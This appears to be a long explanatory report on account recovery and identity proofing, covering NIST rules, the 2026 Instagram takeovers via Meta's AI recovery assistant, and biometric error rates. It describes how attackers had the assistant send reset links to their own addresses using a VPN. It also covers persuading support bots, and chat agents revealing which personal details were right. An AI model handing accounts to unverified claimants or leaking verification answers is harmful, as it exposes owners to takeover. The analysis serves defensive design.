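If a code is sent to an address the claimant has just supplied, the owner and an impostor are both almost certain to succeed. The ratio of the two probabilities is about 1, so success barely changes the odds that the claimant is the owner. If the code is sent to an address already in the account, the owner might succeed 95% of the time and an impostor 1%, which would give a ratio of 95 (these figures are invented). A system that records both events as "email verified" loses this difference, so the record should state whether the address was in the account before the request began.

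### The "claimant-chosen address"

In section 4.2, NIST has the service send the recovery code to a "claimant-chosen address". Read in isolation, this could mean any address the claimant types into the chat, which would be the wrong procedure.

The surrounding text suggests a narrower meaning, that the claimant must choose from a list of recovery addresses already saved to the account. The preceding sentence describes services that let users maintain recovery addresses, and the passage later requires support for at least two. A new address must also be confirmed with its own code before it joins the list. If a claimant could name any address during recovery, the list would serve no purpose, and anyone could recover any account that required only one issued code.

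The notification rules also imply that the recovery code goes to an address already in the account. They require a letter in certain cases where the only other notification address in the account is the one that received the code.

The word "claimant" is weaker evidence, because the standard does not use "subscriber" consistently. The rule on new recovery addresses refers to a subscriber instead, whom NIST's *Glossary* defines as someone enrolled in the service. This may suggest that only a known user can add an address, but the recovery rules also use "subscriber" for people who have yet to prove who they are.

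Section 4.2 never states that users must log in before adding a recovery address, so readers have to infer it. NIST does require a login at AAL2 or AAL3 to access accounts that contain personal information. A company writing rules for an AI agent should state explicitly that the agent may send a recovery code only to an address that was in the account when the request began, and that nobody may add an address without first logging in or completing recovery.

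### Notifications and waiting periods

NIST requires services to support at least two notification addresses per account. After a recovery, the service sends a notice to every stored address except postal ones. It must send a letter if the account has only postal addresses, if the recovery was at AAL3, or if the only non-postal address is the one that received the recovery code. If an intruder takes over a user's mailbox and deletes the email notice, the user can still see the text message if a phone number is also on file.

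This protection fails if an AI agent replaces the email address before resetting the password, because notice of the reset then goes to the impostor. NIST gives binding and recovery as examples of events that require a notification, but section 4.6 does not mention changes to the notification addresses. A service can fill this gap by notifying the old address of the change, as Saxe advises, and by continuing to send notices there for some time afterward.

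Some takeovers will still go unnoticed. The owner may have abandoned the old addresses or may live with the impostor, who can pick up the letter. Even an owner who reads the notification may see it only after the impostor has copied private messages or emptied the account.

The notification must also explain what recipients should do if they did not request the recovery. If its instructions lead to the same AI agent, the agent will face two people who each claim to own the account. A link in the message could let the recipient freeze the account without first convincing the agent that they own it. Using the link would show that the recipient controls an address from before the recovery, which is enough to justify a temporary freeze but not to hand over the account.

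A delay gives the owner time to act before an impostor gets in. NIST notes that recovery may involve long waits but does not prescribe one. Google's *Why your account recovery request is delayed* describes holding unusual requests for a few hours to several days, depending on the risk. Google notifies the owner, who can deny the request. The wait may be longer for people who have turned on two-step verification.

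Users who cannot provide Apple's usual recovery evidence may have to wait "several days or more", according to Apple's *If you forgot your password and can't sign in*. Signing in or using a device that is still signed in to the account cancels the recovery request. The owner may therefore stop an impostor by continuing to use an iPad, without having read any warning. Automatic cancellation can also inconvenience genuine claimants, whom Apple tells to switch off signed-in devices that they cannot use.

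Delays are worst for an owner whose account an intruder already controls, because the intruder keeps access while the owner waits. A service can reduce this harm by freezing payments and messages during the waiting period. An AI agent can start that period within seconds of a request, but it should have no tool for shortening it.

### Whether an AI agent is a "CSP agent"

NIST permits application-specific recovery methods if there is a documented risk analysis. This clause looks like the most promising basis for letting an AI agent approve recoveries. It gives "interaction with a CSP agent" as an example, but the standard does not separately define "CSP agent".

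The related definitions suggest that proofing agents and trusted referees are human. NIST defines each as "an agent of the CSP who is trained" for the work. In the proofing volume, Temoshok and colleagues write that different individuals can fill these roles, and they describe those individuals as vetted. They also distinguish attended proofing from unattended proofing, which is completely automated and requires no interaction with an agent. An AI system would fit more naturally under unattended proofing.

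The standard repeatedly uses "agent" for trained people, and it would probably have mentioned language models if the term were meant to include them. A broader reading is still possible, because in ordinary usage an agent is anyone or anything that acts on another's behalf, and companies routinely call their support software an agent. The definitions of proofing roles also do not strictly govern recovery.

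An AI conversation could be an application-specific method even if the AI is not a "CSP agent", because the standard gives interaction with an agent only as an example. The dispute therefore mainly affects the risk analysis. Under the narrower reading, a company could not assume that its software shared the safeguards of a vetted and trained employee, and would have to show how the software itself performed.

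The clause is relevant when the agent's judgement replaces some of the required proof. Many uses of AI would not need it. If the agent only requests that a code be sent to a recorded address, and separate software checks the code, the service is using issued recovery codes through a chat interface.

NIST treats "risk analysis" as a synonym for risk assessment, which includes identifying and estimating risks, examining threats and vulnerabilities, and considering protections. The company would therefore need some estimate of how often the agent approves impostors, including persistent ones, and not just a report of how much customers like it.

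Suppose an AI agent wrongly approves one impostor in 1,000. If the attempts are independent, an impostor who starts 100 separate chats will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. His chance would probably be higher, since he could learn from each refusal. With 100 guesses at a six-digit code, his chance would be 0.01%. Limiting the number of conversations would help, provided that the limit applied to the account and did not reset with each new chat.

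### Whether the clause can replace recovery codes

For accounts that have never been through proofing, NIST states that recovery SHALL require a saved code, an issued code or a recovery contact. NIST also states that application-specific methods MAY be used, but this general permission should not override the specific requirement. On this reading, an AI agent could add a conversation to Ben's recovery but could not accept it in place of his codes.

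The best objection is that this leaves the clause with very little effect. The AAL2 and AAL3 rules also list what a claimant must provide, and none of the lists includes an application-specific method. Together the lists cover every account, so if they are all exhaustive, no application-specific method can ever be sufficient alone. It seems odd for the standard to permit a method "to recover a subscriber account" if that method can never recover one on its own.

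The objection shows that the drafting is poor, but not that a company may ignore the lists. The clause still has a use if it allows additional steps, such as a call from trained staff after the codes for a valuable account have been verified. If it let companies ignore the lists, any CSP could avoid the rule for unproofed accounts by writing a risk analysis, and SHALL would mean little.

The tailoring step better suits a company that wants to do without the codes, because it lets the company substitute a comparable control if it justifies the change in writing. For Ben's account, the company would need to explain why a conversation with a language model protects him about as well as two codes from different methods.

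## The 2026 Instagram takeovers and the check that was missing

Most Instagram accounts, like Ben's, have no proofed identity behind them, so recovery depends on the email addresses and phone numbers already on file. In spring 2026, attackers got into as many as 20,225 of these accounts through an AI recovery tool that sent password reset links to email addresses the attackers supplied.

### What Meta reported

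The fullest first-hand account is Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general. It concerns High Touch Support, an AI-assisted tool that people locked out of Instagram could ask for a reset link by email. The system should have rejected any address that did not match the one on the account, but it sent the link anyway, and the recipient could set a new password. That was enough to log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication (2FA), which asks for a second proof, such as a texted code.

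An intruder could then read private messages, see the owner's date of birth and contact details, and perhaps reach linked services. Meta wrote that it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had accessed.

Meta's notice to Maine's attorney general, described in this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, gives a total of 20,225 potentially affected people, including 30 in Maine. Nebraska had 37. Maine's listing dates the first attacks to about 17 April, and Meta discovered the problem 44 days later, on 31 May, for an average of about 460 accounts a day. The daily number probably rose sharply at the end, when instructions were spreading on the messaging service Telegram. The start date is also uncertain, because Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites reporting that Telegram users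 had discussed the flaw since March, the month Meta launched its assistant widely.

The total probably covers users worldwide. Nebraska and Maine together have about 3.4 million residents and 67 potentially affected users. At the same rate, the whole United States would have about 6,700, or a third of the total, though two small states are a weak basis for an estimate.

Reports differ on whether 20,225 is a minimum or a maximum. The newsletter *this week in security* wrote "at least", but Meta called its count an upper bound. Meta counted users without 2FA whose passwords were reset through the tool and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. SecurityWeek pointed out that some of them may have been owners recovering their own accounts. The count is a maximum only for users who meet Meta's criteria. It leaves out owners with 2FA whose passwords an attacker changed, although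 they would also have found that their old passwords no longer worked.

Meta says that on the day it discovered the problem, it disabled the tool and cancelled every outstanding reset link the faulty path had produced. It put the affected accounts behind an authentication checkpoint and told their owners to reset their passwords. Meta promised to fix the check before relaunching the tool, so that the system compares email addresses with the account's records before any reset begins. It also said it was reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms. The letter gives no relaunch date and doesn't mention any outside review of the fix.

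The attacks may have continued for longer than the letter implies. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said on Monday 1 June that the company had fixed the problem. The next day more users reported losing their accounts, and members of a Telegram channel said the method still worked, according to TechCrunch's *Instagram is alerting users who were targeted by hackers* (2026). But some owners may have been late to notice an earlier takeover, and people selling stolen accounts had a reason to claim they could get more. TechCrunch also cautioned that the hackers might not have used the same technique on all the accounts.

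### The best-known victims

404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* broke the story on 1 June. It linked the method to takeovers of accounts belonging to the Obama White House, the cosmetics retailer Sephora and John Bentivegna, the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that attackers posted pro-Iranian images and messages on the White House and Space Force accounts. Before the takeover, the White House account had last posted in 2017.

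Other attackers wanted the usernames. Short names, common forenames and names of countries sell as collectibles, and the group that released the video claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars in total. This is an unusual case of the problem of valuable accounts without a proofed identity, because most of the value can lie in the name itself, so even an account with no followers or posts could be a good target.

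The White House account is the most famous example but also the most doubtful. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed the takeover but disputed that the attackers had used the support assistant. Stone also called claims that the attacks had hit world leaders "totally false", according to Security Magazine. The case for a serious failure does not depend on these high-profile accounts, since Meta accepts that strangers used the tool to reset other people's passwords.

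### Two accounts of the cause

According to early press reports, attackers talked a chatbot into giving them the accounts. The main evidence is a video that hackers circulated. *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by tricking Meta AI support chatbot* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reports that the attacker in the video apparently used a VPN to make his internet traffic seem to come from the target's presumed location. He asked the assistant to add a new email address to the account, then gave it the code it sent to that address. The chat then displayed a button for resetting the password. Franceschi-Bicchierai's outlet confirmed that the code had arrived in the mailbox seen in the video, so the hackers are unlikely to have faked that step.

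Experts quoted in Reuters' *Analysis-High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) treated the episode as a case of a model that could be persuaded and linked it to prompt injection. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, made a similar point to Krebs on Security, comparing AI bots to human support staff, who can also be tricked because they are eager to help.

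Meta gave a different explanation four days after the first reports. It wrote that "the tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path" that failed to compare the two addresses.

If the press version is right, the model could decide whether to refuse a request and decided badly. Better instructions or a more sceptical model might have stopped many attackers, and an attacker's success would have depended partly on how he worded his request. If Meta is right, the model only had to collect an address and pass it on, and ordinary program code was supposed to reject the wrong addresses. A more sceptical model might still have turned some attackers away, but anyone with a plausible story could still have exploited the bug.

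The two versions overlap a good deal, since an attacker can ask for a link, the model can make the tool call, and the code behind it can fail to check the address. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought the exchange hardly qualified as prompt injection, and criticised Meta for letting a chatbot skip through the whole recovery process. The published descriptions support him, as the attacker in the video makes a plain request and does not appear to argue with the model or try to override its instructions.

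Meta's defence of the tool depends on treating the faulty code as separate from it. Yet in the same letter, Meta describes the vulnerability as being in "an AI-assisted account recovery system", which evidently includes that code. It also says that disabling the tool removed the vulnerable path from production, which suggests that the path mainly served the tool, even if engineers regarded it as separate. And if the tool "functioned as intended", Meta intended it to accept an address from someone it had not identified. That design is reasonable only if a later step reliably rejects addresses that are not on the account.

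The versions also differ on what happened to the account's records. In the press version, the assistant added a new address to the account before the reset. Meta mentions only a link sent to an address that was not associated with the account. If the assistant did add the address first, later warnings might have gone to the attackers instead of the owner.

Meta could settle much of this by publishing the model's instructions, a description of its tools and some figures from its logs. Persuasion may have mattered if the assistant used judgement, refusing some unfamiliar addresses and accepting others, but not if it simply forwarded every address. The code's history would show whether the comparison had ever worked and whether the bug was older than the assistant. Meta's promise to "fix" the check implies that one existed, but its lawyer may have chosen the word loosely. Litigation or a regulator's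 inquiry could reveal these details.

Both sides had an interest in their version of events. Meta had a commercial reason to prefer an ordinary bug to a gullible AI. Reuters reported that it had pledged up to $145 billion for AI infrastructure and that its shares fell more than 5% after the incident. The hackers had a reputation to build. Still, the failed comparison is the better-supported cause, because it explains the takeovers whether or not the model was gullible. The model's gullibility would not explain why the software behind it sent a link to an address that was not on the account.

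### Whether two-factor authentication held

Quartz (2026) reported that the flaw let attackers bypass 2FA, and Tangermann wrote that changing the email address let them complete 2FA. Some victims said the same, according to CPO Magazine. Meta maintained in its letter that an attacker could log in after the reset only if the owner had not turned on 2FA.

The hackers agreed with Meta on this point. Krebs on Security reported on 1 June, before Meta had explained anything, that those who released the video said their method had failed on every account with multi-factor login. People advertising an exploit have little reason to invent a limit on it. Engadget corrected its story on 10 June to clarify that attackers had requested resets on accounts with 2FA but had not got into them.

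The reports may conflict because people confused resetting a password with logging in. The tool apparently let an attacker start a reset without the second factor, so an owner with 2FA could receive reset messages she had not asked for, or even find that her password no longer worked. She might well take this for a bypass of 2FA. The emailed code in the video may also have confused people because it resembles a 2FA code, but it was part of the recovery process and went to the attacker's own mailbox.

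Meta's total of 20,225 cannot settle whether attackers also got into accounts with 2FA, because the company counted only users without it. Meta and the hackers agree, which makes a general bypass of 2FA unlikely, but some victims' stories could still be true. For example, an attacker who had also stolen a victim's phone number might have received the second code.

### The destination of the code

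NIST's standard did not bind Meta, but its recovery rules are still a useful test of Meta's design. On the most sensible reading, they allow a service to send a recovery code only to an address that was in the account when the request began. Applied correctly, this rule would have prevented all the takeovers that Meta describes, because an attacker would also have needed access to the owner's mailbox or phone. Franceschi-Bicchierai notes that the attack worked because the attacker never had to get into the owner's email.

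A developer who took NIST's phrase "claimant-chosen address" literally might have built roughly the system the attackers found. That system would have passed any test of whether the code arrived and whether the claimant entered it correctly.

The rule helps owners less if they have lost control of an old address. An account inactive since 2017 may list a former employee's mailbox, or one at a domain that someone else could now register. Sending the code to the recorded address would still have stopped a stranger using a new mailbox, but not an attacker who first acquired the old mailbox.

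### A second proof

Instagram accounts contain private messages and dates of birth, so the standard would require an AAL2 login, which needs more than a password. If the reports about 2FA are right, this requirement would have kept the attackers out despite the address bug.

The recovery rule for such accounts has a similar effect because it requires two items. A single code sent to the wrong mailbox would have left the attacker without the second item. The destination rule fails completely if the software that enforces it has a bug, but a requirement for two independent items can still protect the account if the check on one of them has a bug.

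Meta could have extended this protection to everyone on Instagram by making 2FA compulsory, but more owners who lost their phones would then have been locked out, and some of them would have needed the recovery tool.

### Notification

The notices that NIST requires after a recovery should have exposed the campaign early, though they would not have stopped the first takeovers, because an attacker could finish one within minutes. Under Meta's version of events, the owner's address was still on file when the reset happened, so a notice could have reached her.

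Meta did not say in its letter whether the faulty path sent notices, but at least one victim received messages. Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, told Franceschi-Bicchierai that she had seen several reset attempts in a day and that someone had changed her password without her knowledge. She told Reuters that she got her account back in five to ten minutes, but few owners would know as well as she did what to do.

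The 44 days are hard to explain if notices worked as NIST intends. If even 1% of the 20,225 users had received a notice and complained, Meta would have had about 200 complaints. Either few notices reached owners, few owners acted on them, or the complaints never reached anyone who could see the pattern. Victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human about their problem, so the last explanation is plausible.

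### Anomaly checks

Meta already used familiar devices and locations as signals in account recovery. In March it wrote that its AI could also prevent a takeover by noticing a new location, a changed password and profile edits, which might each look harmless to a human reviewer (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety*, 2026).

The attackers got around the location check with a VPN. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the owner asks for help from her usual area 90% of the time, while a careless impostor happens to be there 2% of the time. A match then multiplies the odds that the claimant is the owner by 0.90/0.02 = 45. Once impostors learn to match the location, they also appear to be there about 90% of the time, and the ratio falls to 1. Many people display their home town on their profile, so the location is easy to fake.

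An unfamiliar phone still looks unfamiliar through a VPN, and there were other warning signs: a new email address, a new password and, on the White House account, the first post in nine years. A check that weighed these signs together might have held some resets for review. It would also have held many genuine ones, because people who have lost a phone request resets from a new device and often use a new email address.

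Meta could have run a much simpler check on its own records by counting the reset links it sent each day to addresses that were not on the account. The count should have been zero, because Meta intended the system to reject those addresses. On average, it would have been hundreds a day. This check needs no model of suspicious behaviour and produces no false alarms, provided that it uses the addresses that were on the account before the request began. A company that tracked only the figures NIST recommends could still miss the problem if it recorded these resets as successful recoveries.

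### A rule Meta already had

Meta's description of the bug implies that the company already had the most important of these rules. It wrote that the system should have rejected unfamiliar addresses, and its promised repair amounts to enforcing NIST's destination rule for email. Adopting the standard as a written policy would therefore have changed little by itself. The standard would have helped mainly by calling for a fresh risk assessment of the new reset tool. A tester with two accounts could have asked for one account's reset link to be sent to the other's address and checked whether it arrived.

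Meta had also identified the general danger in advance. In its annual report of 29 January 2026, it warned of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to investors, and classed the Instagram case as one whose type of risk Meta had already disclosed.

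In its quarterly report of 30 April, Meta added AI agents to the list of parties that attackers might induce to disclose information. It also changed "may introduce" to "have introduced" in a warning about vulnerabilities from new products. Attackers had by then been using the recovery tool for almost two weeks, according to the date in Maine's listing. Meta did not discover this for another month, so the new wording was presumably not about Instagram, and Allmendinger and colleagues found nothing in the revision specific to the incident. Investors could learn from the warnings that AI agents could be a weak point, but the warnings gave Instagram users no reason to turn on 2FA before 31 May.

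## Proofing channels and whether an AI can be the examiner

Sending reset links only to addresses on file would have kept strangers out of the Instagram accounts, but it doesn't help an owner who has lost access to all of those addresses. If the service proofed her identity when she joined, it can let her repeat the proofing. An AI support agent's role in that could range from explaining how to hold the camera to deciding whether she is the account's owner.

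### Four channels and three steps

Temoshok and colleagues classify identity proofing by location and attendance. In remote proofing, people use their own devices wherever they are, while in on-site proofing, the CSP controls the location and the equipment. A session is attended if a proofing agent, or a trusted referee who handles exceptional cases, takes part.

| | Unattended | Attended |
|---|---|---|
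| Remote | An app captures the document and face, and software decides | A secure video session with a trained person |
| On-site | An automated check at the CSP's own kiosk or workstation | A trained person in the room or on the kiosk's screen |

A CSP can use any of the four proofing channels at IAL1 and IAL2, but it must design them to give comparable assurance. A bank would break this rule if it required a passport in its branches but accepted a plausible explanation in its AI chat.

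All four types follow the same three steps. Resolution means collecting enough information to single out one person among everyone the service deals with. Validation means checking that the evidence is genuine and accurate. Verification means checking that the person presenting the evidence is its rightful owner.

A thief with Ana's stolen passport gets through resolution and validation because the passport is real and its details are correct, so only verification can stop him. If a forger puts his own photograph into a copy of her passport, his face matches the picture, so validation has to detect the forgery.

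### One remote check, from camera to decision

Ana lost her phone in a lake, bought a new one, and opened her bank's account recovery page. The page starts a remote unattended identity check.

The app first asks her to hold her passport in front of the camera. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, the web version of the proofing volume's general rules, requires live capture, so the app must take the picture during the session. Software must also look for signs that the camera is pointing at the physical passport rather than a screen or a printout. A saved photo that a claimant uploads to a chat window would not meet these requirements, however well the model reads passports.

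The software then looks for two kinds of fraud. FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026) defines a counterfeit as a copy made by someone other than the issuing authority, and tampering as the alteration of a genuine document. The software compares the machine-readable lines at the bottom of the page with the printed details, and the bank checks those details against a reliable source. If the app can read the passport's chip, the software can check the issuer's digital signature, which is much harder to fake than printing.

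Next Ana takes a selfie. Liveness detection, or presentation attack detection, tests whether the camera is seeing a live person rather than a printed photograph or a mask. Passive systems analyse an ordinary picture or video, while active systems prompt her to make a movement, such as blinking or turning her head. A separate program compares her face with the passport photograph and accepts the match if the similarity passes a fixed threshold.

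An attacker can also bypass the camera with an injection attack, feeding forged video into the connection between the device and the bank's software, for example through a program that imitates a camera. NIST requires CSPs to look for virtual cameras, emulated devices and phones with their built-in restrictions removed, and to analyse all images for signs of forgery. It also recommends device attestation, in which the phone supplies technical proof of what it is. NIST acknowledges that live capture and liveness detection cannot stop every injection attack. It sets no maximum error rate for detecting forged media, but CSPs must record which fakes they tested and how many they missed.

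The bank should also look for signs of fraud, such as by checking whether someone recently moved Ana's phone number to a new SIM card. Even if every check passes, the system still has to confirm that this Ana is the one who holds the account.

### The error limits

NIST sets numerical limits for three of these checks:

| Check | Impostors it may accept | Owners it may reject |
|---|---|---|
| Document inspection | 10% of fraudulent documents | 10% of genuine documents |
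| Face match | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Liveness detection | Under 7% of impersonation attempts with a spoof | No limit |

The limits for documents are much looser than those for faces. The trade publication Biometric Update reported that they come from an earlier US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) test of 12 systems, and that DHS had not released the detailed results.

If a system only just meets the limits and its errors are independent, an owner has about an 89% chance (0.90 × 0.99) of passing both the document check and the face match. More than one owner in ten would therefore fail, not counting any that liveness detection rejects.

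The forger who puts his own photograph in Ana's passport has a 10% chance of success. He is alive and matches the picture, so the 1 in 10,000 figure does not apply to him. Recovery can be safer than the original enrolment in this respect, because the bank already has Ana's photograph from enrolment. If it compares the selfie with that photograph, the forger has to defeat the face match or the liveness check.

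### What independent tests found

DHS tested commercial products at a Maryland test facility in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. The agency examined face matching, document inspection and liveness detection separately, and set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for each measure.

Face matching did best. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* describes a trial of 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers. Ten systems met every threshold, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, but three rejected more than half of genuine matches. On the median system, false matches were 11 times as common when the impostor was demographically similar to the victim, which would turn a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 into about 1 in 900. Attackers can choose victims who resemble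 them, and some attackers are their victims' siblings.

Document inspection did worst. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven systems accepted too many fraudulent documents and four rejected too many genuine ones. Only one system met both thresholds. Another rejected 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones, which would exceed NIST's limit.

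One system rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes. The likelihood ratio for a pass was therefore below 0.03/0.10 = 0.3, so passing was evidence that a document was fake. A result this strange may reflect a poor configuration, but it is still a good reason for a company to test a product with its own customers' documents before relying on it.

The published accounts differ on how varied the documents were. Biometric Update mentions only Maryland and California, while Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* describes more than 2,000 documents from 24 states. Microblink was one of the vendors tested. If the documents came only from those two states, a company can learn little from the results about its customers in the other 48.

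In the liveness trial, eight of the 12 passive systems met the threshold for accepting real people, but only one met the threshold for stopping spoofs, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of real people. Three of the six active systems met the threshold for stopping spoofs. One stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of real people.

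Poor conditions make these errors more common. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine passive liveness systems with 634 paid volunteers and three phone models. Seven systems wrongly rejected fewer than 3% of people on every phone in office light with staff guiding the volunteers. Four did so when an app took the picture automatically, and only one did in near darkness. One system that rejected almost nobody in office light rejected 66% of people in low light on an iPhone 14, but 4% on a Galaxy S22.

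From these results, Howard and colleagues estimated that a typical system would reject 1.4% of real users in office light, 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. They tested only real users, so the study does not show whether poor conditions also help attackers. The lighting in the automatic trial was a different colour, which may explain part of the difference.

The best evidence on complete products is older. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, had 3,991 people try five products on their own phones. Four products wrongly rejected 10.5% to 15.8% of people, and the fifth rejected 53.1%. These rates exclude people who gave up partway, so the share who failed to get through was probably higher.

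One of the five products rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than others. NIST now requires that biometric error rates for any demographic group be no more than 25% higher than the overall rate. For example, if a face match fails for 0.6% of all users, it may fail for at most 0.75% of any group.

None of these studies measured how often an impostor gets through a complete product. Fatima and colleagues tested only genuine users, and DHS tested the parts separately. A company therefore cannot use them to estimate the overall rate of wrongful recoveries, but it can conclude that vendors differ enormously and that photographs of documents are the weakest part of the process.

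### Personal questions in a chat

Temoshok and colleagues forbid verifying identity through knowledge-based verification, which asks for personal facts such as a date of birth. A credential service provider may still use it in fraud management, where a wrong answer could reasonably raise suspicion, but a right answer cannot replace verification. NIST also states that knowing a Social Security number does not count as evidence of identity.

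These questions are especially tempting to use in a chat or phone agent because claimants can answer them in words, without a camera or other equipment. But a date of birth, unlike a recovery code, never changes, and anyone who has seen it in a breached database can supply it. The Instagram intruders could see their victims' dates of birth, so they could use what they learned in one takeover to answer the questions in another.

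An agent can also reveal the facts it is checking. Suppose a claimant gives a name, postcode and date of birth, and the agent replies that only the postcode is wrong. The claimant knows that the other two are right and can try another postcode. NIST requires CSPs to prevent failed applicants from working out which details were accurate. A model that tries to be helpful will tend to tell them, so it shouldn't have access to the correct answers.

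Real account owners forget things and make typos, which gives the agent a reason to accept answers that are close but not exact. Accepting them also makes it easier for an impostor to pass by guessing.

### Cloned voices

Temoshok and colleagues include voiceprints, numerical descriptions of how a person speaks, among the biometrics that software may compare during proofing. A remote voice comparison would have to meet the same general limits as a face comparison, including the one on liveness. The AI agent's own impression that a caller sounds like the customer would not count, because nobody has measured its error rate under the required conditions.

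Software can now convincingly copy a person's voice from recordings, and many people have posted recordings of their own voices online. EPIC, a US privacy group, warned NIST in its *APA Comments* on the draft guidelines that AI was making both faces and voices easier to spoof. It recommended moving away from collecting biometrics remotely and toward checks on the user's own device, with in-person or live help as an alternative. An on-device check can't help Ana until she has a device that the bank recognises.

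Voice seems the weaker of the two over a telephone. The bank's app can look for a virtual camera on Ana's phone, but the bank can't check a caller's microphone in the same way on an ordinary call, so a cloned voice played into the line may leave few traces. A passport has a photograph to compare with a face but no voice recording, so the bank would need a reliable earlier sample. The DHS rally did not cover voice, so a company that relied on voice would need to run its own tests against current cloning tools.

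Voice cloning also weakens recovery contacts. A wife who gets a call from someone who sounds like her husband and asks for a code should call him back on a number she already has, or give him the code in person.

### The duties of a proofing agent

An AI support agent that examined evidence itself would be doing the work of a proofing agent. NIST describes that role in terms that suggest a human, but the duties are also a useful test of whether software could do the job. NIST requires the following of CSPs that use proofing agents:

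- They must train the agents to compare faces, including those of relatives, twins and lookalikes, and to recognise signs of fraud.
- Agents who inspect documents must know the layouts, security features and common signs of tampering for every type the CSP accepts.
- The CSP must assess these skills and reassess them every year. It must also reassess document inspection when significant new threats appear.
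- Agents need suitable equipment, such as magnifiers and ultraviolet lights or high-quality video, and a way to flag suspected fraud.
- In remote sessions, agents must know the signs of manipulated video, and the process must include unpredictable requests, such as passing an object in front of the face.
- The CSP must have insider-threat controls to detect and prevent collusion between its staff and impostors.

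Software could perform some of these duties fairly well. A company could test a model on thousands of pairs of twins, and repeat the test after every change to the model rather than once a year. The model could also ask for random movements and flag suspicious cases. Neither a model nor a person on a video call can feel the raised lettering on a driving licence.

The insider-threat rule is harder to apply. Nobody can bribe a language model, but an employee who can edit its instructions or tools could make it approve a friend. The company's controls would have to cover anyone with that access as well as the support staff.

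An AI examiner's errors can also spread further than a human's. A corrupt human proofing agent can approve only the cases he handles, but an attacker who finds wording that makes the model approve him may be able to use it in every conversation until the company notices. Testing the model once, as if it were a single employee, would badly underestimate this risk.

### What NIST requires of AI

Section 3.8 of the main volume sets requirements for using AI. They apply to all the uses NIST lists, including biometric matching, checking evidence, detecting fraud and assisting users (for example, through chatbots).

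The duties to document, disclose and assess privacy risks, already mentioned, come from this section. Organisations must also tell those who use their technology how often they update their models. Temoshok and colleagues recommend, but do not require, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general method for assessing AI systems' risks.

These rules may be awkward for a company that rents its model from a developer, because it would need a description of the training data that the developer may not want to give. The rules would change little for a social network, which may have no client organisations to inform.

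Section 3.8 sets no error limit for a chatbot and does not mention which decisions it may make. One could argue that NIST therefore allows a language model to examine evidence, and the argument has some support because remote unattended proofing already leaves the whole decision to software, much of it AI. That software has to meet the limits for documents, faces and liveness, and section 3.8 does not exempt a language model that does the same work.

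Elsewhere in the volume, Temoshok and colleagues require that human staff be available to overrule automated decisions that users dispute. A company that removed all its support staff could not comply, even if its AI were very accurate.

### The European rules for people and software

ETSI, a European standards body, is much more explicit about who examines the evidence. ETSI's *Electronic Signatures and Trust Infrastructures (ESI)* (2025), better known as TS 119 461, covers identity proofing for services such as those that issue certificates for electronic signatures. It has two levels, Baseline and Extended. The level that a remote check can reach depends partly on whether people, software or both do the work:

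| Remote session | People only | People and software | Software only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended | Baseline | Up to Extended | Not available |
| Unattended | Baseline | Up to Extended | Up to Extended, but only with a digital identity document |

ETSI notes that full automation is not relevant to attended proofing because attended proofing needs a registration officer. Having an AI agent on a video call would therefore not make an unattended session attended. NIST does not state this conclusion, but it can be inferred from NIST's text.

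NIST and ETSI differ most on photographs of physical documents. NIST lets software alone approve one during unattended proofing, while ETSI requires a person to examine it. For the Extended level, ETSI requires software to examine it too. ETSI lets software work alone only if the document is digital and has data the software can check directly. The DHS results support ETSI's caution, since most of the document systems missed the threshold for stopping fakes.

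ETSI also limits human examiners, who can reach only the lower level without software. If an officer and a face-matching program work in parallel and disagree, the process has to stop, so a sympathetic officer cannot overrule a failed match. ETSI also allows a different arrangement, in which the officer takes over when the program's result is unclear.

The standard has some commercial importance. Biometric Update's *Namirial obtains ETSI certification for remote identity proofing* reports that Namirial obtained certification to meet requirements due to become mandatory in May 2026. Those requirements concern trust services and do not oblige a social network to follow the standard when it recovers accounts.

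### Guiding, collecting and deciding

"Using AI for identity checks" can mean any of three jobs, and the case for having the AI support agent do them is much stronger for some than for others.

Guiding the claimant is the easiest role for an AI agent to defend. NIST describes a process assistant, who helps with needs such as translation or accessibility and takes no part in decisions. NIST defines the assistant as an individual but sets no requirements for the role. ETSI requires automated guidance throughout unattended checks. An AI agent could tell Ana in her own language to turn on a light, and the study by Howard and colleagues suggests that this would prevent some wrongful rejections.

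An agent that guides users through proofing can also help an impostor. If it explains that the liveness check detected the edge of a mask, the attacker can use a better mask next time. ETSI lets a service either give the reason for a failure or report only that the process failed. A sensible compromise is to give the agent a short list of harmless reasons, such as poor light or a blurred picture, and withhold the rest.

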